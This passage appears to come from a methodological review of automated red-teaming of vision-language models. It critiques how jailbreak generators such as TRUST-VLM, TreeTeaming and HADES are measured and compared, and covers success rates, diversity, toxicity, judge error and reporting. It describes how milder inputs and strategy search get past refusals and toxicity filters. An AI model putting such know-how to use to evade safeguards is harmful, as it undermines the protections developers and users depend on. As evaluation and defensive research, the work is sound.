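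The choice of diversity measure matters a great deal. Song and colleagues found that embeddings mostly reflect the subject of the request. In one test, pairs of attacks with the same request and the same strategy had an average cosine similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered it to 0.65, while changing the request lowered it to 0.35. A generator can therefore use one strategy on 500 different requests and still get a fairly high diversity score.

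To correct for this, they remove the part of each embedding that identifies the request before measuring distances. With the correction, the diversity of the method ADV-LLM on AdvBench fell from 0.305 to 0.004, while CoFiBreak's fell only from 0.372 to 0.363. The two methods look fairly similar without the correction, but almost all of ADV-LLM's measured diversity came from differences between the requests.

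They also counted strategies directly, with a list of 397 that was not used in training. Against three recent commercial models, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct strategies as SEMA for the same number of successful attacks.

### Evidence from vision-language models

In *ARMS*, Chen and colleagues (not the team behind TRUST-VLM) call repetition a persistent failure of automated red-teaming. In the multimodal version, the generator keeps reusing a few text templates or image edits even when the harm being tested changes. They measured success and diversity against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, on the StrongREJECT collection of harmful requests:

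| Method | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| ARMS | 95.2% | 0.423 |
| X-Teaming | 72.1% | 0.216 |
| SI-Attack | 37.1% | 0.294 |
| FigStep | 3.3% | 0.205 |

ARMS comes first on both measures, and FigStep, which always uses the same kind of image, comes last. But ARMS can combine 17 attack methods and take up to 30 steps per request, whereas FigStep is a single fixed method. The table is good evidence that a larger and more flexible search can have both high success and high diversity, but it can't show how much variety ARMS would keep with a smaller search.

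ARMS limits repetition directly by keeping only one past attack in memory for each combination of harm category and strategy, so a popular strategy can't displace the others. It also sometimes explores without using its memory. The published settings imply that the chance of this is 100% on the first request, 43% on the second and 12% by the fifth, then levels off at 10%. Over 60 requests, that makes about seven explorations without memory. The memory limit probably does more for variety than this exploration, which is frequent only in the first few requests.

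Exploring all the time was worse for success. When Chen and colleagues kept the chance from falling, the success rate dropped from 95.2% to 86.0%. (They describe another setting, with a decay rate of 2, as too slow, but by their own formula it is faster than the default of 1.)

TreeTeaming compares its strategy tree with an unstructured list. This is a closer comparison because the two versions differ mainly in how they organise the search. Li and colleagues found that the tree did better against GPT-4o on both success and strategy diversity.

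The search rules may explain why success and diversity improved together. TreeTeaming refines each strategy at most twice, however well it works, so no single strategy can use up the budget. It refines only strategies whose success rate is above a threshold, which starts at 40% and falls to 10% as the tree grows. When it adds a strategy, the language model is given the whole tree and must propose something different.

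Variety can also raise the success rate directly if a question counts as a success when any strategy works on it. If two strategies each work on half of the questions, their combined success rate is 50% when they work on the same half, 75% when their successes are independent, and 100% when they work on opposite halves. The weaker of two strategies doesn't help a generator that is judged one attempt at a time, but it may help a lot when a tester can try both on each question.

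### How a better search moves the limit

The conflict between success rate and diversity is strict only when the set of known test cases is fixed. In the bookshop example, no mix of the three question types that succeeds 78% of the time can have an entropy above about 0.2. But if the generator discovers a fourth type, a photograph of the book's last page, that also succeeds 80% of the time, it can send half character questions and half photographs. The success rate is then 80% and the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. Both are higher than before, and the bookshop learns about a second weakness.

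Finding the fourth type takes attempts that could have gone to a question already known to work. If the generator uses 20 of its 100 attempts for exploration, at the untrained success rate of 29%, and the other 80 for character questions, its overall success rate is about 70% instead of 80%. If the exploration finds nothing, those ten points are lost. The loss is smaller when the generator has more attempts, since using 20 of 1,000 for exploration would lower the success rate by only one point.

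## What low toxicity and close alignment cost

Exploration reduces a generator's successes. Keeping test cases mild, or close to one harm, can also reduce them, but by how much depends on the target model, and sometimes it has no effect.

### Why toxicity doesn't predict the failure rate

A test case produces a failure only if the target answers it and the answer is harmful enough to count:

failure rate = share of cases answered × share of answers harmful enough to count

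A milder test case usually gives the target less reason to refuse. But the target may also miss what the case is asking for and give a harmless or vague answer. Suppose the bookshop tries three kinds of question on a strict assistant and a lax one (the figures are invented):

| Question | Strict assistant | Lax assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the murderer? | 2% × 95% = 1.9% | 80% × 95% = 76% |
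| Which character do readers misjudge? | 60% × 70% = 42% | 90% × 70% = 63% |
| Is the ending satisfying? | 95% × 10% = 9.5% | 95% × 10% = 9.5% |

Replacing the blunt question with the indirect one raises the strict assistant's failure rate by 40 points and lowers the lax assistant's by 13.

Real targets differ in the same way. When Li and colleagues sent the SafeBench questions undisguised, the failure rate was 15% for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.22% for GPT-4o. HADES, whose test cases nearly all set off toxicity detectors, succeeded on 78.27% of cases against LLaVA-1.5 and 1.33% against GPT-4o. Both targets received the same fixed HADES cases, so the toxicity was identical, but the failure rates differed by a factor of almost 60.

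The pattern across attacks also depends on the target. These are the results from Li and colleagues for seven published attacks, in order of image toxicity:

| Attack | Image toxicity | Failure rate, LLaVA-1.5 | Failure rate, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES | 97.63% | 78.27% | 1.33% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 78.81% | 30.65% | 4.94% |
| FigStep | 60.52% | 42.20% | 3.40% |
| JOOD | 32.15% | 77.41% | 36.54% |
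| CS-DJ | 22.71% | 4.52% | 65.86% |
| MML | 15.81% | 0.00% | 97.80% |
| SI-Attack | 11.44% | 12.85% | 68.57% |

The rank correlation between image toxicity and failure rate is 0.75 on LLaVA-1.5 and −0.93 on GPT-4o (arithmetic), where 1 means the two rankings match and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Seven attacks are too few to estimate either value precisely, but the signs are opposite.

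CS-DJ, MML and SI-Attack, which have the least toxic images after TreeTeaming, all require visual skills that LLaVA-1.5 lacks. This explains their low success rates on that model, so low toxicity isn't necessarily the cause. TreeTeaming reached 100% on the same model with even milder images, so a weak target can fail without toxic images.

Newer models vary just as much. In *OpenRT*, a toolkit that runs many attacks under the same conditions, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that HADES succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5.2, 2% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 33% against Mistral Large 3. MML's success rates against the same models were 4.5%, 75% and 98%. Its milder pictures helped greatly against Claude Haiku 4.5 but made little difference against GPT-5.2.

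Low toxicity doesn't guarantee that an attack will survive a new defence either. Li and colleagues tested two methods, TreeTeaming and MML, and detectors flagged fewer than one in six of each method's pictures. When they added an input defence to GPT-4o, the failure rate still fell by 12.2 points for TreeTeaming and 44.2 points for MML.

### When a mild case gets a vague answer

A target that doesn't recognise a harmful request may answer something else entirely, which *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* classes as "irrelevant".

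Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind TreeTeaming, looked for this effect in VLMs in *Towards Effective MLLM Jailbreaking Through Balanced On-Topicness and OOD-Intensity*. They scored how close each input was to the original harmful request and how unusual its image was. They report that inputs close to the request drew more harmful answers but also more refusals, while very unusual inputs avoided refusals but led to harmless or vague answers. In one example, a judge counted a reply as a successful attack although it only discussed legal and ethical concerns.

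The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlation between closeness to the request and harmfulness was 0.114, so closeness accounts for only about 1.3% (0.114²) of the variation in harmfulness. The other cited correlation, −0.232, is between the two input scores and has no direct bearing on the replies.

Their harmfulness score has a more basic problem. A moderation model rates the request and the reply for eleven kinds of harm, and the printed formula is:

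harmfulness = ½ × the reply's highest rating + ½ × the sum of the differences between the reply's and the request's ratings

The second half of the score rises as the reply's harm ratings differ more from the request's, although it is meant to reward replies that match. Suppose a request is rated 0.9 for one kind of harm and 0 for the rest. A reply with the same ratings scores ½ × 0.9 + 0, or 0.45. A harmless reply, rated 0 for every kind, scores 0 + ½ × 0.9, which is also 0.45. The published results are consistent with this flaw. The comparison attack, CS-DJ, succeeded on 30.27% of cases against GPT-4o and 4.40% against Claude 3.5 Haiku, yet the average harmfulness scores were 0.50 and 0.49.

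Grading the reply itself works better. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints the StrongReject instructions, which use a scale of 1 to 5 to rate how convincing and how specific a reply is. If a tester rescaled both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them, a full spoiler rated 5 and 5 would score 1, and a convincing but vague hint rated 4 and 1 would score 0.375. Under the same instructions, a judge in doubt should give the higher rating. If that raised the hint's specificity rating from 1 to 2, its score would be 0.5, and it would count as a failure under a cut-off of 0.5.

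A specific answer can still be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made language models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and then used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals. Accuracy in maths fell by up to 92%. A failure rate that ignores accuracy would count all of these answers, right or wrong.

This loss seems to shrink as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measures how 28 jailbreaks affect the accuracy of five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, on harmless biology questions. When allowed to think for as long as possible, Opus 4.6 lost very little accuracy under nearly all of them, although losses tended to persist on tasks that require a lot of reasoning. Most of the 28 jailbreaks can't get past the filters on current products, and the study covers only one family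 of models. Still, a tester shouldn't assume that a strong model will give a useless answer to a heavily disguised request.

### TRUST-VLM against HADES

Chen and colleagues compared TRUST-VLM directly with HADES, an attack that makes no attempt to keep its inputs mild:

| Measure | TRUST-VLM | HADES |
|---|---|---|
| FDR | 99% | 100% |
| Text diversity | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Image diversity | 0.50 | 0.32 |
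| Text alignment | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Image alignment | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Text toxicity | 12% | 83% |
| Image toxicity | 51% | 99% |

The target was probably LLaVA-1.5, because TRUST-VLM's diversity and alignment scores match the ones reported for that model.

The one-point gap in FDR is no evidence that HADES is more effective. With 300 cases each, it would mean three unsuccessful cases for TRUST-VLM and none for HADES. If the two methods were equally good, three unsuccessful cases among 600 would all belong to the same method about a quarter of the time. The result doesn't show that the methods are equally good either, because almost everything works on this target and a better method could not score much higher.

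The comparison also depends on which of TRUST-VLM's published rates is used. With the 95% from the main results, the gap would be five points, too large to attribute to chance at this sample size. Li and colleagues measured 78.27% for HADES on LLaVA-1.5, which differs from the 100% here by far more than the one point between the methods.

A harder target should separate the methods better. On GPT-4o, the published rates are 82.04% for TRUST-VLM and 1.33% for HADES. Some of that gap must come from retries, since TRUST-VLM could rewrite each case up to 50 times, while HADES sent each fixed case five times.

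The difference in toxicity would matter a great deal in a product whose filter blocked every test case with text or an image that set off any of the detectors. At most 1% of the HADES cases would reach the target, because 99% of the images would be blocked. Between 37% and 49% of TRUST-VLM's cases would get through, depending on how much the flagged texts and flagged images overlap. Even if all of TRUST-VLM's unsuccessful cases were among those that got through, the product would fail on at least 36% of TRUST-VLM's cases and at most 1% of HADES's (arithmetic).

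TRUST-VLM's lower toxicity came with at most a one-point loss in this comparison, and would be a large advantage against a filter. But the two methods differ in many other ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of low toxicity. Measuring that effect requires changing one part of a single method.

### Testing TRUST-VLM's claimed trade-off

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind, called ablations, on LLaVA-1.5. TRUST-VLM normally shows its generator eight worked examples and puts two hints in each test case. One ablation cut the examples to one, and the other cut the hints to one:

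| Measure | Default | One example | One hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDR | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| Text diversity | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Image diversity | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Text alignment | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Image alignment | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Text toxicity | 11.67% | 19% | 22% |
| Image toxicity | 51% | 60% | 59% |

They interpret the first ablation as a trade-off in which fewer examples make the generator behave more like a targeted jailbreak, with more successes but less variety and more toxicity. This interpretation holds only if the increase in FDR is real.

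A standard check divides the difference between two rates by the amount of random variation to expect:

z = difference ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the rate for both groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases. If there is no real difference, chance produces a z beyond ±1.96 only about 5% of the time. With 300 cases in each version, the combined FDR for the first ablation is 96%, and z is 0.02 ÷ 0.016, or 1.25. The same calculation for the other rates gives (arithmetic):

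| Change | z for FDR | z for text toxicity | z for image toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight examples to one | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Two hints to one | 0.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

Chance could explain the increases in FDR but not those in text toxicity. Even when both simpler versions are pooled, z for the FDR is only 1.1. Diversity also fell sharply in both ablations, although the paper gives no margins of error for it. The evidence that the simpler versions produce worse test cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they find more failures.

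To have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase from 95% to 97%, a tester would need about 1,500 rounds for each version (arithmetic). Comparing the FDR on the first attempt would take less testing, because TRUST-VLM's refinements eventually bring most rounds to success, which leaves little room for a difference in the final rate.

Both ablations compare toxicity against the same default run, so if that run happened to have unusually low toxicity, both increases would look too large. The image results are also close enough to 1.96 that a repeat could easily fall below it.

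On this target, using eight examples instead of one increased variety and lowered toxicity without clearly reducing the number of failures found. A well-trained target might refuse openly harmful cases. The more toxic version could then have the lower FDR, and there would be no trade-off between low toxicity and FDR.

A better prompt generator can make attacks both milder and more successful, just as a better search can improve both success and diversity. In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), removing a component that reasons about safety lowered the attack success rate by 7.17 or 7.84 points, depending on the judge, and the share of prompts that got past a text filter by 7.66 points. Without guidance from earlier harmful results, the generator drifted towards prompts that were either ineffective or openly explicit.

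### How alignment limits diversity

The conflict between alignment and diversity is stricter, because it follows from geometry. If every test case is close to the same point, the cases can't be very far from one another.

Let a be the average cosine similarity between the test cases and one description of the harm, and assume a is positive. Scaling every embedding to length 1 doesn't change any cosine. Let m be the mean of the test cases' scaled embeddings.

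1. The part of m that points in the direction of the description has length a, because it is the average of the individual cosines.
2. No part of a vector can be longer than the whole, so the length of m is at least a.
3. The square of m's length equals the average similarity over all pairs of test cases, including each case paired with itself.

The average pairwise similarity is therefore at least a², which gives:

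diversity ≤ 1 − a²

Excluding each case's pairing with itself raises the limit by a factor of n/(n − 1), or about 0.3% for 300 cases.

In two dimensions, let the description be (1, 0) and the two test cases (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Each case has a cosine of 0.6 with the description, and their cosine with each other is 0.36 − 0.64, or −0.28. The average over all four pairings, including each case with itself, is (1 + 1 − 0.28 − 0.28) ÷ 4 = 0.36, or 0.6². The diversity is 1 − 0.36, or 0.64, which is the highest possible at this alignment because the two cases differ from the description in opposite directions.

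The limit falls quickly as alignment rises. It is 0.75 for an alignment of 0.5, 0.42 for 0.76 and 0.19 for 0.9.

TRUST-VLM reports a text alignment of 0.76 and a text diversity of 0.88, more than twice the formula's limit of 0.42. This is possible because the limit applies only when both scores come from the same embeddings, and Chen and colleagues measure alignment by embeddings but text diversity by shared word sequences. TRUST-VLM also chooses a new activity for each round, so the test cases are close to many different descriptions, which can be far apart. For images, both scores come from CLIP, and the measured diversity of 0.50 is below the 0.93 that an alignment of 0.26 would allow even with a single description.

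The limit matters most when a tester studies one narrow harm. Suppose two generators write cases for the same spoiler, and the tester measures everything with the same embeddings. The first has an alignment of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.15, and the second has an alignment of 0.6 and a diversity of 0.32. The second looks about twice as varied, but it reaches half of its limit of 0.64, while the first reaches about 79% of its limit of 0.19. Publishing diversity as a share of the limit, beside the raw score, would make the comparison fairer.

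Averaging embeddings can also hide poor alignment. Li, Zhang and colleagues split a request into parts and compare the average of the parts' embeddings with the original request. Parts that stray in opposite directions can then get a perfect score. In the two-dimensional example, each case has a cosine of only 0.6 with the description, but their average, (0.6, 0), has a cosine of 1.

### How alignment can raise toxicity

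Staying close to the harm can also make a test case more toxic, because the most direct way to match a description is to repeat its words. If the planned activity is "reveal who murdered the colonel", the question "Who murdered the colonel?" will probably score higher for alignment than "Which character do readers misjudge?", but it also contains the word "murdered", which a detector might flag.

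How much this matters depends on the harm. A description of violence or hatred contains many words that detectors flag, while a request for unqualified financial advice can be explicit without using any. A generator can also avoid those words while keeping the meaning, as TRUST-VLM instructs its generator to do.

The published averages don't show the effect. In the ablation with one hint, text alignment fell slightly, from 0.76 to 0.73, while text toxicity almost doubled. HADES has lower text alignment and much higher toxicity than TRUST-VLM. But these comparisons are between different generators, and the HADES cases were scored against category names. A better test would compare the average alignment of flagged and unflagged cases from one generator.

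A tester who selects cases by alignment score should make this comparison first. Suppose detectors flag 12 of 100 test cases, and 10 of them are among the 50 with the highest alignment. Keeping only those 50 would raise the toxicity from 12% to 20%, although the generator hadn't changed. The tester would avoid favouring blunt cases by asking a person whether each case targets the intended harm and keeping every case that does.

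## Comparing red-teaming methods and reporting the results

Suppose one generator gets a spoiler out of the bookshop's assistant in 65% of rounds, and a rival does so in 40%. These rates describe only the rounds that the tester ran, so they don't by themselves show that the first generator is better across all the rounds that the tester might have run. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published success rates often don't support such claims, and set out the conditions under which the rates would.

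### What a success rate estimates

They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a poll estimates an election result. The probability depends on the harmful goals the test is meant to represent, the attack conditions (such as the number of attempts) and the criterion for success. For the bookshop, it could be the chance that a customer who asks about a randomly chosen novel gets a usable spoiler within five attempts.

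A comparison of two rates requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and that each rate accurately measure its own probability ("measurement validity"). A larger sample can't make up for failing either condition.

An older comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, a text model from 2023, fails on coherence because its two scores measure different things. Generation Exploitation, which varies how randomly the target picks its words, scored 89%, and GCG scored 31%. But Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses to each harmful prompt and kept the most promising one, while GCG collected a single response. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

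In the experiment on 100 prompts mentioned earlier, Chouldechova and colleagues reran Generation Exploitation, collecting 49 responses to each prompt at each of 49 settings. The single-response rate stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random, because more prompts then had at least a small chance of success. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from combining random settings with many tries. (On the smaller 7B version, the single-response rate also rose noticeably.)

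They then tried a very simple attack on Llama 2 7B Chat, sending each of 160 plain requests 50 times with highly random sampling. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, which used a similar number of tries but a different judge, the best of 17 published jailbreaks reached 88% and most of the others stayed below 60%. Anyone reporting success within 50 tries should therefore also report the success rate of 50 plain repetitions.

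TreeTeaming shows how much the conditions matter for VLMs. Li and colleagues report three success rates against GPT-4o:

| What the generator used | Success rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Strategies and test cases developed on GPT-4o | 87.6% |
| Strategies developed on DeepSeek-VL, with new test cases refined on GPT-4o | 81.6% |
| Finished test cases developed on DeepSeek-VL | 18.8% |

All three are valid success rates for the same method and target. The 87.6% rate is relevant to a developer with unlimited access to the model, and the 18.8% rate to an attacker who can practise only on a weaker model.

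The prompts, as well as the judge, can make a result invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten "political activities" prompts from the study of 17 jailbreaks against the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate. Answering would clearly have violated the policy for one prompt and clearly would not have for two. The other seven were borderline. Many asked only whether the model *could* do something. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence of danger.

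### Whether a shared benchmark is enough

Many of the mismatches above would disappear if everyone ran the same test. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) takes this approach to attacks on VLMs, with standard data, methods and scoring on one platform. A ranking can also be correct without accurate rates. If a judge has the same error rates on every target, and flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, the measured rate rises with the true rate, so the ranking will be right on average even if every measured rate is wrong.

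Judges' error rates vary by target. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that succeeded on 24% of requests against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a judge that follows fixed rules. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. In a shared benchmark with only one of these judges, the choice of judge would have determined which model looked safer.

In their worked example, two equally safe systems have measured failure rates of 46% and 60% because the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate are each 14 points higher on the second system. Those differences would produce a 14-point gap whatever failure rate the systems shared. A shared benchmark can therefore separate systems 60 points apart, but a five-point gap means little until someone has checked the judge on each system.

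The ranking also applies only to the benchmark's own questions. TreeTeaming's success rate against GPT-4o for "illegal activity" was 84% on SafeBench and 99.9% on MM-SafetyBench, another public collection. No whole number of that collection's 97 questions equals 99.9%, so the figure may be an average over several runs. If a developer trains a new model on the benchmark, the model's score can improve without the model becoming safer in general.

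A fair comparison doesn't always require identical tests. For example, to compare the bookshop's assistant in English and French, a tester needs different questions but the same definition of a spoiler. A shared benchmark is enough to roughly rank targets whose results are far apart, and it is a good starting point for comparing the others.

### TreeTeaming's comparison with TRUST-VLM

Li and colleagues write that TreeTeaming outperforms TRUST-VLM by 5.56 points on GPT-4o, 87.60% against 82.04%. They couldn't run TRUST-VLM themselves because its code was not public, so they copied its results from the paper by Chen and colleagues. The two sets of figures differ in nearly everything that determines a success rate:

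| | TRUST-VLM | TreeTeaming |
|---|---|---|
| Harm questions | Activities written by the generator, in six categories | 500 SafeBench questions in ten categories |
| Judge | Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge; either is enough | Llama Guard 3 |
| Toxicity detectors | Four for text, six for images; one alarm is enough | One for text, one for images |
| Refinements against GPT-4o | Up to 50 | Up to 5 per sample, with up to 15 strategies |

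In the appendix to TreeTeaming, Li and colleagues acknowledge that it used 5 refinements against 50 for TRUST-VLM, although they swap the two methods' names in the sentence that explains the difference. TreeTeaming may not have won with fewer attempts per question, because it also tried several strategies. Li and colleagues define the success rate as successful attacks divided by queries, which leaves open how they combine the strategies. The rate rose with the number of strategies, as it would if a question counted as a success whenever any strategy worked. In that case, TreeTeaming could make up to 90 attempts at a question (15 strategies, each with an original test case and 5 refinements), compared with 51 for TRUST-VLM.

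Li and colleagues also say that their other TRUST-VLM figures are for five refinements. This is doubtful for the 95% on LLaVA-1.5, which matches Chen and colleagues' headline result. In their experiment on refinement limits, most categories needed up to ten refinements to reach about 90%, so the 95% probably comes from a limit above five. The 98.66% on Qwen-VL appears to be the average of only three categories (98%, 98% and 100%), while TreeTeaming's 99% on the same model covers ten.

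The choice of harms matters even more on GPT-4o. Four categories have similar names in both papers:

| Harm | TRUST-VLM | TreeTeaming |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 96.00% | 84% |
| Violence or physical harm | 95.83% | 84% |
| Hate | 75.56% | 96% |
| Sexual content or pornography | 56.25% | 90% |

TRUST-VLM is ahead in two of these categories and TreeTeaming in the other two, so a tester who cared mainly about violence would reverse the published order and rank TRUST-VLM first. Each category has few rounds, and even the overall gap could be due to chance. TreeTeaming's rate amounts to 438 failures in 500 questions. Chen and colleagues report 200 rounds for TRUST-VLM, so its 82.04% rate would mean about 164 failures. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from these counts, runs from about −0.5 to 11.7 points.

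Both teams ran HADES, which allows a rough comparison of how strict their tests were. Against LLaVA-1.5, HADES scored 78.27% in Li and colleagues' paper and 100% in the other, which suggests that Li and colleagues used the stricter test. If so, TreeTeaming's 100% on that model is more impressive than its five-point lead over TRUST-VLM implies. However, the HADES test cases may have differed, so this is weak evidence.

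The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that TreeTeaming has a 5.56-point advantage on GPT-4o. Its leads of 15 points on DeepSeek-VL and 13 on Qwen2-VL are too large to be due to chance, but different questions and judges could explain them. Its pictures are probably less toxic, since the reported figures of 9.86% and 51% are far apart, but the size of the difference is unknown. Both papers show that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could often be led to give responses that safety classifiers flag. The comparison between TreeTeaming's tree and its unstructured list is also fairly reliable, because Li and colleagues ran both versions on the same questions with the same judge.

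### Stating uncertainty

Even a valid rate is uncertain because it comes from a limited number of trials. A 95% confidence interval shows how much: if testers repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. For a failure rate p from n independent trials, the Wilson interval is:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

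TRUST-VLM's 95% on LLaVA-1.5 would be 285 failures in 300 rounds, for which the calculated Wilson interval is 91.9% to 96.9%. With 200 rounds, the other number in the paper, the interval would be 91.0% to 97.3%. The simpler formula p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) is unreliable for rates near 0% or 100%. For a target that never fails in 300 trials, it gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval extends to 1.3%. Neither formula accounts for the judge's errors, which require the separate correction described earlier.

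Both formulas also assume independent trials, and red-teaming trials rarely are. Suppose the bookshop writes ten questions about each of 100 novels and finds 500 failures. Treating these as 1,000 independent trials gives a margin of ±3.1 points. But if the assistant either spoils a novel every time or never does, there are really only 100 observations, and the margin is ±9.8 points. For m equally related cases per novel, the usual approximation multiplies the margin by:

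√(1 + (m − 1) × correlation between cases about the same novel)

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives ±7.3 points. Resampling avoids having to estimate the correlation:

1. Draw 100 novels at random from the original 100, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all ten results for each novel drawn, and calculate the failure rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

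In a red-teaming test, the harm question corresponds to the novel. When two methods attack the same questions, each draw should include both methods' results on the questions drawn, and the tester should record the difference between their success rates. This can make the interval much narrower. Suppose method A succeeds on 60 of 100 questions and method B on 50, with 48 in common. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated gives a difference of 10 ± 14 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Pairing the results by question gives 10 ± 7, because the two methods' results differ on only 14 questions.

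None of this covers a generator that learns, because retraining it might produce a different generator. Tava's three training runs ended with first-try success rates of 85%, 58% and 77%. The mean is 73%, with a 95% t-interval of ±34 points, calculated from the three rates. With the same spread, five runs would give ±17 points and ten would give ±10. Sending more test cases from one trained generator would not reduce this uncertainty.

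### Weighing four measures

One method dominates another if it is no worse on any measure and better on at least one. Testers can then choose the better method without deciding which measure matters most, but dominance is rare. In the main results of Chen and colleagues, TRUST-VLM dominates neither of the two published collections, because JailBreakV-28K has lower text toxicity and RTVLM has slightly more varied images (0.52 to 0.50). A difference that small shouldn't determine which method is better, so testers should agree beforehand on how close two scores must be to count as a tie.

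When neither method dominates, the tester can set limits on three of the measures and compare failure rates among the methods that meet them. The bookshop might require that people judge at least 90% of the cases to be on target, that diversity is at least 0.6, and that detectors flag no more than 15% of the texts. The tester should choose limits that suit the purpose of the test and set them before seeing the results, because a small change in a limit can change which methods pass. For example, TRUST-VLM passes and HADES fails with a limit of 55% on image toxicity, but both fail with a limit of 50%.

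Adding the measures into one score looks simpler, but the weights can decide the winner. Take two invented generators with the same alignment and toxicity:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| FDR | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Diversity of wording | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Average with 70% of the weight on FDR | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The order reverses when the weight on FDR passes 60%. It can also reverse with fixed weights. If the tester measures diversity by embeddings and gets 0.15 for A and 0.25 for B, the equally weighted averages become 0.525 and 0.475, and A ranks higher. B's cases are still more varied, but the embedding scores cover a narrower range and so affect the average less. A report that has to include a total should print the four measures beside it and give the weights at which the order changes.

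### From raw failures to distinct weaknesses

A developer who wants a list of things to repair can compare methods by what remains after checking. In this invented example, two generators each send 1,000 queries to the bookshop's assistant:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures according to the judge | 400 | 150 |
| Failures that people confirm | 300 | 135 |
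| Confirmed failures that are spoilers | 240 | 120 |
| Distinct weaknesses behind them | 6 | 15 |

A's failure rate per query is 40% and B's is 15%, yet B finds 15 weaknesses and A finds only six. B's responses also take less work to check, since people have to read 150 of them instead of 400. A is still worth running if it finds something that B missed. If B also finds four of A's six weaknesses, the two generators together find 17.

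The last row depends on how people group the failures, so they should agree on the rules beforehand and not know which generator produced each case. Both generators also need the same number of queries, because new weaknesses become harder to find as the list grows. A generator that finds 15 in 1,000 queries won't necessarily find 30 in 2,000. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next confirmed spoiler will reveal a new weakness. The chance is roughly the number of weaknesses seen exactly once, divided by the number of confirmed spoilers. If five of B's weaknesses appeared only once, its chance is 5 ÷ 120, or about 4%. If one of A's weaknesses appeared only once, its chance is 1 ÷ 240, or about 0.4%.

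The count gives every weakness equal weight. A developer may care more about one serious flaw on A's list than about several minor ones on B's, so the results should include the list as well as the count.

### How MLCommons reports multimodal failures

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has a jailbreak benchmark for text systems and for systems that take text and images. Its main measure is the "Resilience Gap", which MLCommons describes as the degradation in a system's performance under attack. MLCommons first measures how safely a system responds to a user who isn't trying to break it, then attacks the system. For text systems, it takes this baseline from 1,200 prompts in twelve risk categories. MLCommons' *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* divides the attacks into text-only, image-only and combined ones, which is useful because a weakness in reading images needs a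 different fix from one in reading text.

All 39 models in one round of testing did worse under attack than in the baseline. The gap between baseline and attack performance separates the effect of the attack from failures that happen anyway, but it can mislead on its own. For example, if one system gives safe responses 95% of the time normally and 85% under attack, while another goes from 70% to 65%, the second has half the gap but fails on 35% of attacks instead of 15%. Readers therefore need both rates as well as the difference.

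MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports grades for text systems relative to a reference system, without naming the systems. Three earned "Very Good", meaning somewhat better than the reference, and none earned "Excellent". The grades are easy to read, but buyers can't use them to choose a product because the systems are anonymous, and a grade alone doesn't show the failure rate or its uncertainty.

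*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026) lists the Multimodal Safety Test Suite among its keywords, but images remain a small part of the wider programme. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 59,624 test prompts and only 477 test images. Spread evenly over twelve categories, that would be about 40 images each, which is enough for only a very rough failure rate in any one category. Four failures in 40 trials, for example, would give a confidence interval of 4% to 23%.

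The Resilience Gap covers only one of the four measures, failures. It omits diversity, alignment with the target harm and test-case toxicity. This matters less for a fixed benchmark than for a new generator, because a fixed benchmark gives every target the same cases, so its publisher could measure the other three once for everyone.

The same distinction applies to system cards, in which developers publish safety results for a new model. A result such as "98% safe on image-and-text prompts" would imply a 2% failure rate, but only for the prompts, judge and number of attempts used in that test. It would not show whether the prompts were varied, aimed at the intended harms, or so blunt that any model would refuse them.

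### A reporting checklist

A report on a red-teaming test should include:

- the harms and questions tested, the exact version of the target, and whether its filters were on
- what counts as one trial, the attempt budget, and what the generator learned from the target between attempts
- the number of failures and trials in each category, as well as the percentages
- the definition of a harmful response, and the judge's error rates for each target and method
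- the number of cases rejected as off target or invalid, and the failure rate with and without them
- diversity, alignment and toxicity scores, with the models that produced them and the part of the test case that they cover
- intervals that allow for related cases, and the results of each training run
- the result of simply repeating the plain request as many times as the method's budget allows
- which figures come from other papers, and how the conditions there differed
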